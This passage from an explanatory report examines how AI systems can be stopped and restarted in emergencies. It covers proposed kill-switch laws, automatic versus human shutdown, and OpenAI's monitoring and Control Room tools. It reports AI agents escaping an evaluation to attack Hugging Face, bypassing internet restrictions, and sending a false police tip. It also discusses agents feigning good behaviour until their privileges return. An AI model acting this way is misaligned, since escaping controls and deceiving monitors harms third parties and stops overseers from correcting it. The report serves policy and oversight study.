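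The next requirement is a diagnosed cause, but a complete explanation may take too long. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before anyone had established why two had crashed. The US regulator lifted its ban in November 2020, after specifying repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again. Regulators also grounded the Boeing 787 after batteries failed on two of them in January 2013, and airlines could resume flights once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. The regulators wanted proof that the danger had gone, and Perez points out that neither ban had an end date or required the accident investigation to finish first.

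That proof is harder to provide for an AI agent, because blocking one harmful action may leave its cause in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes between blocking an event, repairing the part that caused it, and repairing whatever that part has since influenced. If an agent saved a false instruction in its memory and other agents copied it, the company has to correct the original, find the copies, test whether they still affect behaviour and disclose what it couldn't check.

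Going back to a saved version needs testing too. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the earlier settings, the matching tool versions and any steps needed to restore the service. It also warns that some actions can't be reversed, so a company should identify them before letting an agent take them.

A tested repair may still fail in ordinary use. That is a reason to restore access in stages, as the US government did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes an automatic version for agents. After a confirmed attack, the system restores the last saved state and reduces the agent's privileges by one level, then raises them again after a run of safe actions, for example five.

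Five harmless actions are very weak evidence that an agent is safe. An agent that does something harmful once in every 100 actions, on average, would pass that test about 95 per cent of the time. The company would have to watch about 300 actions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it. Even that wouldn't be enough for an adversarial system, which might behave well until it regained its privileges. The length of each stage should therefore depend on how much harm the next set of privileges would allow, and the tests should include situations like the one that caused the incident.

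Finally, someone has to approve the restart, and that person should not be under pressure to restore the service. Contracts that guarantee customers a minimum uptime can add to this pressure, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest an exception for emergencies. They also describe how drug companies paused COVID-19 vaccine trials when a participant fell ill. An independent safety board investigated and could recommend restarting, staying stopped or restarting slowly with more tests. Regulators then reviewed its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. An AI company that serves many countries could face similar delays unless their governments agree in advance whose approval is enough.

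The rule also has to cover cases where nobody can prove that the system is safe or that it is dangerous. Perez wants emergency orders to expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that they are necessary, which protects companies from a stop that continues through neglect. Gruetzemacher's escalation has no such time limit. A rule could combine the two by requiring a fresh decision at each deadline but keeping the system off while the cause remains unexplained. If the company can't find a reliable repair, O'Brien and colleagues recommend considering alternatives to a restart, including permanently retiring the model.

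## Who may order an AI system stopped, and how quickly?

A company can stop its own AI system whenever it chooses, but a government needs a legal power to make the company do it. Few governments have a power designed for this, and proposals for new ones differ on who should hold them. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it.

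| Power | Who decides | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Commerce Secretary | In force; used against two AI models in June 2026 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Introduced in the House in July 2026; a sponsor proposed changes in November |
| US AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Fast-track blocked in the Senate on 16 September 2026; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
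| California executive order | Nobody yet | Expert panel told in September 2026 to consider a kill switch |
| UK amendment | Secretary of State | Proposed without the government's endorsement |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Available since 2 August 2026; no publicly known use |

### What the US government can do now

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign parties that should not have it. The Commerce Secretary's June 2026 order shows that they can be imposed quickly, because it took effect immediately and without review by other agencies.

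But that order controlled who could use Anthropic's models, not whether they ran. A company that could check its users' nationality might have kept the models available to Americans. The order would then not have stopped an agent acting by itself on the company's own servers.

Officials can also ask a company to stop. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after both companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause. A request is quick because it needs no legal finding, but the company can refuse, as Anthropic did for several hours on 12 June. A company that gives in to pressure also has no formal order to challenge in court.

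### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal for a shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the House of Representatives. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 26 November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will be better placed to try again because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership.

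The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has to comply if it runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The revenue test may leave out the newest models. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill would not have covered Fable 5 in its first months, when people knew least about it. The Homeland Security Secretary could fix this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days and then every year.

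Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to require companies to maintain the ability to stop a system's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Throttling isn't on this list. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* describes a graduated response as part of the bill, but the bill would only require the Secretary to consider mandating one. The government's voluntary standards for shutting a system down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the binding rule.

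The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
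- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission.

The Secretary would have to wait for an incident, but not necessarily for harm, because only the second kind of incident involves it. For example, if an agent got unauthorised access to its own weights, the Secretary could act before the agent copied them anywhere. The fourth kind is so broad that it might include an unwanted purchase by an OpenAI agent. But the Secretary couldn't act on a warning alone, so if researchers showed that a model was likely to sabotage its shutdown next week, the government would have to wait until it tried.

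The government would also have to learn of the incident. Companies would have 15 days to report it, so an order within the first few hours would depend on a voluntary warning or evidence from a victim.

### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would carry out the action itself, because the bill gives the government no direct access to the company's servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out.

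The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has carried out the order. It would have to do all this "as soon as practicable", which sets no fixed deadline. The government would then have to verify the company's confirmation, for example by inspecting the site or examining the records. This would fill one gap in the laws Perez surveyed, which don't require proof that a running system has stopped.

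The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if the Secretary doesn't answer in that time, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders, compared with $2 million for other violations. Even the higher fine may be too low to deter the largest companies. A system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year brings in more than $20 million a day, so its owner could lose more revenue by shutting it down than it would pay in fines. The government could also go to court to enforce the order, but that would take longer.

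The bill has two other weaknesses. It doesn't expressly require drills. The Secretary might be able to require tests as part of maintaining the shutdown capability, but the bill doesn't oblige the Secretary to do so. It also forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company repairs the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore first learn that its shutdown tool was broken when it received an emergency order, and still have 30 days to fix it without breaking the law.

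The bill also has no condition for restart. An order doesn't expire, and the Secretary doesn't have to specify what the company must repair.

### Would it have covered the emergencies of 2026?

Rep. Ted Lieu cited both the OpenAI incident and Anthropic's two models in support of the bill, according to his office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). But the bill might not have authorised an order in either case.

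The bill doesn't count incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation. Arguably, the test ended when the agents left its controlled environment and broke into another company. The second obstacle is harder to get around, because the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others and, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI had not released the model in the attack.

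In Anthropic's case, the government was worried about people misusing the model. There was no covered incident unless the government could show that the model had already done serious unintended damage or otherwise acted against its developer's intentions.

A wider definition could fix both problems if it covered internal models and treated an incident as real once its effects left the test environment. A separate trigger for imminent misuse would cover cases like the one in June, but it would also make it easier for officials to act on weak evidence.

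### A power to act before an incident

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), another bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if nothing has happened yet. Its main sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, so it would not cover a dangerous model that needed less computing power. The sponsors'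 summary mentions a power to raise the threshold but not one to lower it (the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

An emergency would usually begin with a provisional order:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent, after consulting the department's own head of AI security. That official can't veto the order.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to respond and repair the problem. If the danger is too imminent for this, the Secretary can skip the step but must explain why in writing.
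3. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It includes a timeline for compliance and the criteria for lifting it. If a repair could remove the danger, the order must describe that too.
4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
5. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

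These rules would have addressed two problems of June 2026: the lack of written evidence and the lack of agreed terms for the models' return. From the start, Anthropic would have had a description of the danger and the criteria for lifting the order.

It could also have used its main defence, that other public models could find the same software flaws, because help with a cyber weapon counts only if it "is not publicly available". It isn't clear that this defence would have succeeded, because another clause excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, but only if that source isn't an AI model of the same general kind.

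The bill could also apply to an internal evaluation like OpenAI's. But the Secretary would have had to find a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which may be hard to show when agents are stealing another company's data.

The information might still arrive too late. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, but that agency can't issue an emergency order. Independent auditors who find an imminent catastrophic risk would also have up to 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary.

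The two bills would be awkward to combine. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the president, could use any other legal authority to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention this rule, so a company might argue that Homeland Security had no authority to stop its model on those grounds. Congress would have to settle this before passing both.

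### Leaving the switch with the developer

John Kennedy, a Republican senator, wants companies to have a kill switch that no government controls, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the developer would decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block.

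Rand Paul, another Republican, objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed that a committee first study the risks of highly advanced AI. Kennedy refused because another study could cause further delay, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Eight days later, Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name, according to ITPro.

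Kennedy's approach has a major advantage in an emergency because the developer already has the logs and controls and doesn't have to persuade an official before it acts. But the developer may be the one making the mistake, as OpenAI was in its decision of 27 June. A duty to have a switch would not have changed that decision.

The developer and the government could each have the power to order a stop without the other's permission. The developer would act first in most emergencies, and the government could step in if the developer refused to act or failed to notice the problem. A developer that disagreed with a government order would have to obey it while appealing.

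### California and other states

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required kill switches, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide and consider a kill switch, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). He criticised the federal government for failing to create meaningful oversight. His order doesn't give anyone the power to stop a model.

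The FRONTIER Act as introduced would prevent states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. A duty to build a shutdown mechanism doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories, so California could probably still impose one. In November, Trahan's office proposed letting states keep stricter laws in the areas the bill covers, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

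Oregon has taken a more modest approach. On 23 September, Governor Tina Kotek ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI systems and to consider a kill switch for some of them. A state could use its purchase contracts to secure the right to stop a system, without waiting for a new law. But such a contract would protect only the state's own services, and the same model could keep running for everyone else.

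### Britain and the European Union

In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a government minister shut down AI systems or whole data centres if there were a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, but the government had not endorsed it when Computer Weekly published *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules, also backs it.

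The amendment requires more preparation than the American bills do. Data centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. They could restart after an incident only once they had reduced the risk and introduced monitoring. The minister would have to give them as much notice as possible, so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court.

The amendment targets data centres, so it could be used to stop a system whose developer has lost control of it. But it would only work for machines in Britain. The minister could not use it to shut down a model that runs abroad, even if British hospitals and companies depended on that model.

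Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. Outsiders don't know whether it has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about this.

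An order to withdraw a model from the market would not necessarily stop it, because a company could comply by cutting off European customers while still running the model for its own staff. The AI Act's reporting duty might not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI says it had never put the model behind the intrusion on the market. The same argument would make a power to withdraw models from the market difficult to use.

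### Why the law makes it slow to cut the power

If a developer can't or won't stop a system, officials may want to cut the electricity to the data centre where it runs. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could legally do this quickly.

The main reason is that electricity law wasn't written for such a case. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for an urgent order to disconnect an industrial site. The rules also don't anticipate that software in one building could harm people thousands of miles away.

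Authorities might get a court order only after the system has copied itself to another site. A power cut could also fail, for example because the site has backup generators. Faster legal powers would therefore help only if they also let officials give orders to the people who control the generators and the computers.

Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. In their example of the hacking firm, a decision by the developer to stop the agent would not be enough, because the agent ran in rented data centre space beyond the developer's reach.

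Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could probably give an order only to the developer, because the firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million from the system. Orders under the FRONTIER Act also apply to modified versions of a model and to anyone who knowingly acts with the developer in a use that the order forbids. That might include the firm, but it is less clear that it would include the data centre's owner. Neither bill mentions electricity companies. Of the three proposals, only the British amendment clearly puts a duty on the data centre.

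### The case for a statutory power

Lieu compares an emergency order to a product recall. The US government can order contaminated food off the shelves and make manufacturers recall cars with serious safety defects, so he sees no reason to exempt the most powerful AI systems. The comparison works well for models companies sell to the public, but less well for an agent in an internal test, because the danger doesn't come from customers who own the product and the agent can do harm much faster than a shop can clear its shelves.

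A better argument for a new law is that the government will intervene anyway. In June it used export controls because they were available, although they didn't fit the jailbreak Amazon had reported. A specific law could require evidence, limit how long a stop lasts and let the company challenge it.

The law would have to apply regardless of the reason officials give. The FRONTIER Act restricts other federal powers only when officials act substantially because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Secretary lifted the controls on Anthropic's models, he cited the risk of diversion, meaning that the models might reach the wrong foreign users. Officials who wanted to avoid the bill's safeguards could cite diversion again and use export controls as before.

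### The fear of political abuse

*A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch*, an article by The Next Web, says the catch in Lieu's bill is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The same objection would apply to any government that was in a dispute with an AI company or wanted to help one of the company's competitors. The company could permanently lose customers even if the stop lasted only a few weeks.

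The AI Kill Switch Act defines an incident broadly, which makes this fear more reasonable. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. According to FOX 13 Seattle, this happened in internal testing, which the bill excludes. If a released model did the same, a hostile official could call it pursuit of an unintended goal. The proportionality requirement should prevent a total shutdown for something so minor, but if an official ordered one anyway, the company would have to stay offline while it argued this in court.

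The FRONTIER Act has a narrower trigger and a time limit, but it is weak on court review. A company can't ask a court to review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse after 45 days, the company may never get an ordinary court review. The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have begun and ended without a judge considering the evidence.

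Spreading the authority among more people would make abuse harder but could also make the power useless, according to a commentator in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, who recommends a workable chain of responsibility. If an order needs the agreement of five officials, and each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within an hour, the order has only about a 59 per cent chance of going out in that time. If any one of the five can order a short stop, somebody will almost always be available, but the company has to trust all five.

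One answer is to let a single official order a short stop and require more people to agree to extend it. The second decision can be slow because the system is already off. This arrangement protects a company much better against a long stop than against a short one, so it works best if the first order expires within a few days.

### Would it help foreign competitors?

The Trump administration has argued that heavy restrictions on AI could make the United States less competitive with other countries. That argument is stronger against a long pause in development than against an emergency power. Brett Guthrie, a Republican member of the House, opposes a pause because China would not stop, but he supports requiring a kill switch. Lieu makes the same argument against slowing down and points out that his bill doesn't tell companies how to build their models.

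The harm from a stop power depends mostly on how often a government uses it and how well customers can cope. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. Customers might then choose a foreign model that the US government can't switch off. A well-defined trigger and a record of few needless stops would reduce that risk.

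*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, goes further and presents the switch itself as the danger in its title. That could be true of a single remote control for many systems, since an attacker who captured it could shut them all down. The objection is weaker against Lieu's bill, which would leave each company in control of its own shutdown tools. An attacker might still try to forge a government order, so each company needs a quick way to check that an order is genuine.

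### Which safeguards delay a stop?

Safeguards that apply before a stop use up some of the time available to stop the system, while those that apply afterwards don't. The table divides the main safeguards into these two groups.

| Proposal | Before the stop | After the stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Finding that an incident has occurred; consultation with two senior officials | Government audit; report to Congress; request to reconsider; court review |
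| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Preliminary finding; consultation within the department; notice and a chance to repair, unless the danger is too imminent | Hearing; notice to Congress within 3 days; expiry within 45 days; court review only after a final order |
| UK amendment | As much notice as possible, to allow a High Court challenge | Risk reduction and monitoring before restart |

The consultation required by the AI Kill Switch Act could be a short phone call, but the bill makes no exception for when one of the officials can't be reached. Congress could fix this by allowing the Secretary to consult the officials afterwards if waiting would be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act already has such an exception for notice to the developer.

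The British safeguard could cause the longest delay. If an operator could keep its data centre running until the High Court decided, the system might do irreversible harm before the hearing. The minister could avoid this by giving very little notice in an urgent case, since the duty is only to give as much notice as possible. Lieu's bill has a clearer rule, under which a challenge doesn't suspend the order.

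Even with no safeguards before the stop, a government order is unlikely to work within an hour. Officials have to learn of the danger, understand the evidence and contact the company, which then has to act. On 12 June, access to Fable 5 ended nine hours after the government's 90-minute demand. The invented company with 60 minutes before irreversible harm would have to make the first stop itself. A government power is more useful when the danger lasts for days and the company refuses to act, or when a system has to stay off after its owner wants to restart it.

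## Should a person or a program stop the system when minutes count?

The escalator accident near Boston in February 2026 shows that people can leave a working stop button unpressed for many minutes. A man fell at Davis station and his clothing caught in the machinery. About a dozen people walked past before someone called 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. The escalator kept running until a transit employee arrived and pressed the button, more than 22 minutes after the fall, Mothership (2026) reports.

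The button worked, and nobody needed permission to press it. The escalator ran for about four more minutes, so even the caller, who recognised the emergency, apparently didn't press it. In the July accident on the same escalator, a fellow rider pressed the button and the victim escaped with a hand injury, according to Elevator World (2026). The transit authority's campaign or the publicity about the death may have helped.

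A passenger also fell on an escalator at a Washington station in May, and the station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later, according to WMSC's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026). The manager was responsible for the station, whereas each passenger at Davis could leave the problem to someone else. We can't tell from two accidents at different hours whether this explains the difference in response, but experiments suggest that responsibility matters.

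### Why people hesitate

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each respond 31 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one responds is about 84 per cent, so the four extra listeners would have added no protection. A company that sends an alert to three teams may gain little unless one named person has to answer it.

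People who oversee a machine also tend to trust it too much. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. Someone watching an AI agent may likewise fail to question a monitor that reports no problem.

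Frequent false alarms have the opposite effect. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most people responded to about the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. In the earlier example with two checks, 15 per cent of the runs flagged by both were dangerous. Responders who behaved like Bliss's participants would ignore most of those flags, including most of the real ones.

Routine approvals may have a similar effect. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. These users get little practice at refusing, though the figure doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless.

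Time pressure makes emergencies harder to diagnose. A 1983 handbook by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the chance a control-room team has not yet diagnosed an abnormal event is 1 in 10 after ten minutes, 1 in 100 after twenty and 1 in 1,000 after thirty. These estimates rest largely on expert judgement and apply to trained operators who understand their plant's physics. A team facing new behaviour by an AI agent would probably need longer.

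To allow for this limit, engineers design German nuclear plants so that automatic systems can control an accident for the first 30 minutes without operator action.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI chose the same number for a different purpose: the time its staff have to show that a severe alert is false. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this rule on 18 August, and the company's technical report on the Hugging Face incident added details. The procedure works like this:

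1. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the unit of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and its use of tools.
2. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring brings concerning activity to light.
3. The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
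4. Those teams may end the experiment at once. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
5. If nobody answers within a short time, a program will terminate the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this part in August.

OpenAI was also developing tools to halt evaluations by the type of work, agent or task, so that responders wouldn't have to find each run separately. Its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Next Web reports that the company repeated the plan in a letter to two House Democrats on 2 September.

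The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Even within the limits, the notification and the decision can take 30 minutes each. The invented company, with 60 minutes before irreversible harm, would have run out of time before anyone acted. The rule is better suited to dangers that build up over hours, as at Hugging Face. OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, which it had designed with hindsight. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after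 models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

### Who has to prove what

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a run to continue. If the evidence is still unclear when the 30 minutes end, the run stops.

Suppose a company gets 100 severe alerts, of which 15 are real. Within 30 minutes, responders can confirm 5 of the real alerts and rule out 55 of the false ones. They can't settle the other 40, of which 10 are real.

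| Rule | Dangerous runs that continue | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if someone proves danger | 10 | 0 |
| Pause unless someone shows that the alert is false | 0 | 30 |

Pausing is the better default if letting a dangerous run continue does more than three times as much harm as a needless pause. This condition is easy to meet for a research experiment that can resume the next day, but it could be much harder to meet for a model that hospitals are using.

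The default also helps counter diffusion of responsibility. A responder who hesitates to halt an expensive run no longer has to defend that choice alone, because halting is already the rule. But the rule's effect depends on what staff accept as proof. If they explain alerts away as easily as before, the burden of proof hasn't shifted in practice.

### The test of 20 September

An incident on 20 September soon tested the new procedure. An agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to send questions to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours after that, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). If the 30-minute rule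 applied to this alert, staff missed its limit by about two hours.

OpenAI explained that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether to stop it. An automatic stop that staff expect but that doesn't work can be worse than none, because people may wait for it or assume that nothing is wrong because it hasn't triggered.

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI also found similar cases whose severity its monitor had underrated. In some, the monitor treated an agent's failure to get the information it requested as a sign that it had failed to get out, although its requests had reached outside services. This mistake is dangerous under a rule that lets a run continue once someone shows that the alert is false.

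The harm on 20 September seems to have been small, since the agent mostly asked the chatbot for clues to its task. OpenAI still abandoned that model's training and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn (2026) points out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that this was the company's second training pause in less than three months. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

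In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, which makes stopping a job much quicker. Every research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests within 35 seconds, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

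Control Room doesn't rely on the code of each experiment, which researchers often change. It also *fails closed*: if Control Room itself goes down, no model it covers can run. An agent that disabled it would therefore stop itself, but an ordinary fault could also halt a great deal of research. OpenAI started with its most advanced research models and planned to extend the feature to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

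If Control Room works as described, the action that ended the 20 September run would now take at most 35 seconds. But two and a half hours of uncertainty could still precede that action, as they did then, unless a program makes the decision or staff follow the rule more strictly.

### Automatic stops in markets and reactors

American stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent they close for the day. The first two halts don't apply near the end of the trading day. The 7 per cent halt took effect on four days in March 2020. Nobody had to decide during the panic whether the fall was serious enough to halt trading, and everyone knew when it would resume.

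A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market hit both limits on the first day of trading and again three days later, and regulators then suspended the rule. Many investors seem to have rushed to sell as prices approached the limit because they feared they would be unable to sell once trading stopped.

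A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts it down when measurements such as power or pressure leave their safe range. Control rods then enter the core within seconds and stop the chain reaction. Many plants use four sensors for each measurement and shut the reactor down when any two detect an unsafe level. If each sensor independently gave a false signal 1 per cent of the time, two or more would do so together only about 0.06 per cent of the time. A single broken sensor also can't prevent a shutdown. An AI company could combine monitors in the same way, provided they don't miss the same problems.

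During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds and pumps began adding cooling water, both automatically. Operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and cut back the flow, and part of the core melted. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in 1983, the automatic shutdown failed because of faulty circuit breakers, and operators shut the reactor down by hand within about half a minute. People are therefore useful as a second way to order a stop, but it is risky to let them cancel an automatic one before they understand what is happening.

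On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, the trading firm that lost $440 million, began sending millions of unintended orders, and the firm had no adequate automatic limit to stop them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that 97 automatic emails had mentioned the underlying error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. As the losses grew, engineers removed new software from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. The orders continued for about 45 minutes, at an average loss of almost $10 million a minute. If the losses built up steadily, a program that stopped the orders after five minutes would have prevented almost $400 million of them.

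### What each does better

A program is faster than a person, doesn't get tired and applies the same rule at any hour. A person may also hesitate to stop the system for fear of harming their career. But a program can act only on signs someone has taught it to recognise, and it may be unable to tell a real attack from a permitted test. In a cybersecurity evaluation, for example, agents are supposed to look for ways to break into computer systems, so a program that halted every attempt would make the evaluation impossible.

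People can use context to avoid needless halts like these, but they can also use it to dismiss a real danger, as OpenAI's staff may have done on 27 June. Context is most useful when it includes a fact that can show whether the danger is real, such as a record that the agent had permission to contact a particular server.

An automatic stop is also more vulnerable to false signals than a person is. An outsider who learns what triggers it may be able to fake those signals and halt a competitor's service, whereas a person might notice something odd. The risk is lower for a research cluster, where outsiders have little access, than for a public product that anyone can send requests to.

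The choice depends on how much time there is and how much harm a mistake would do. A program should make the first stop when people can't confirm the danger in time and an unnecessary pause would do little harm. Both conditions hold for most internal training runs and evaluations. Where a sudden stop could hurt someone, a program can throttle the system or switch to a fallback while a person decides what else to do. People should make the less urgent decisions, such as whether to restart the system or delete a model, because waiting a few more hours does little harm once the system is off.

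### Sharing the decision

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mixed arrangement that the company already uses for an internal model that works on long tasks. An automated monitor follows the whole session and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and may resume the session if the alarm was false. This combines a fast stop with human judgement. But the user wants the task finished and may resume too readily, so someone else should decide when the alert is severe.

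A company can also delegate authority in advance. Its leaders might state in writing that the incident lead on duty may stop any research run for up to 24 hours without asking anyone. The lead then doesn't have to wake an executive or guess whether the executive would approve. OpenAI says it is clarifying who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate systems and approve their return. After the confusion of September, it would help to also specify what staff should do when an expected automatic stop doesn't happen.

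Another option is to let any employee start a short pause and require senior staff to extend it. Toyota's factories have a similar system, in which any worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call a team leader. If the leader hasn't dealt with the problem by the time the car reaches a set point, the line stops. As in OpenAI's rule, the person who wants work to continue has to act before a deadline.

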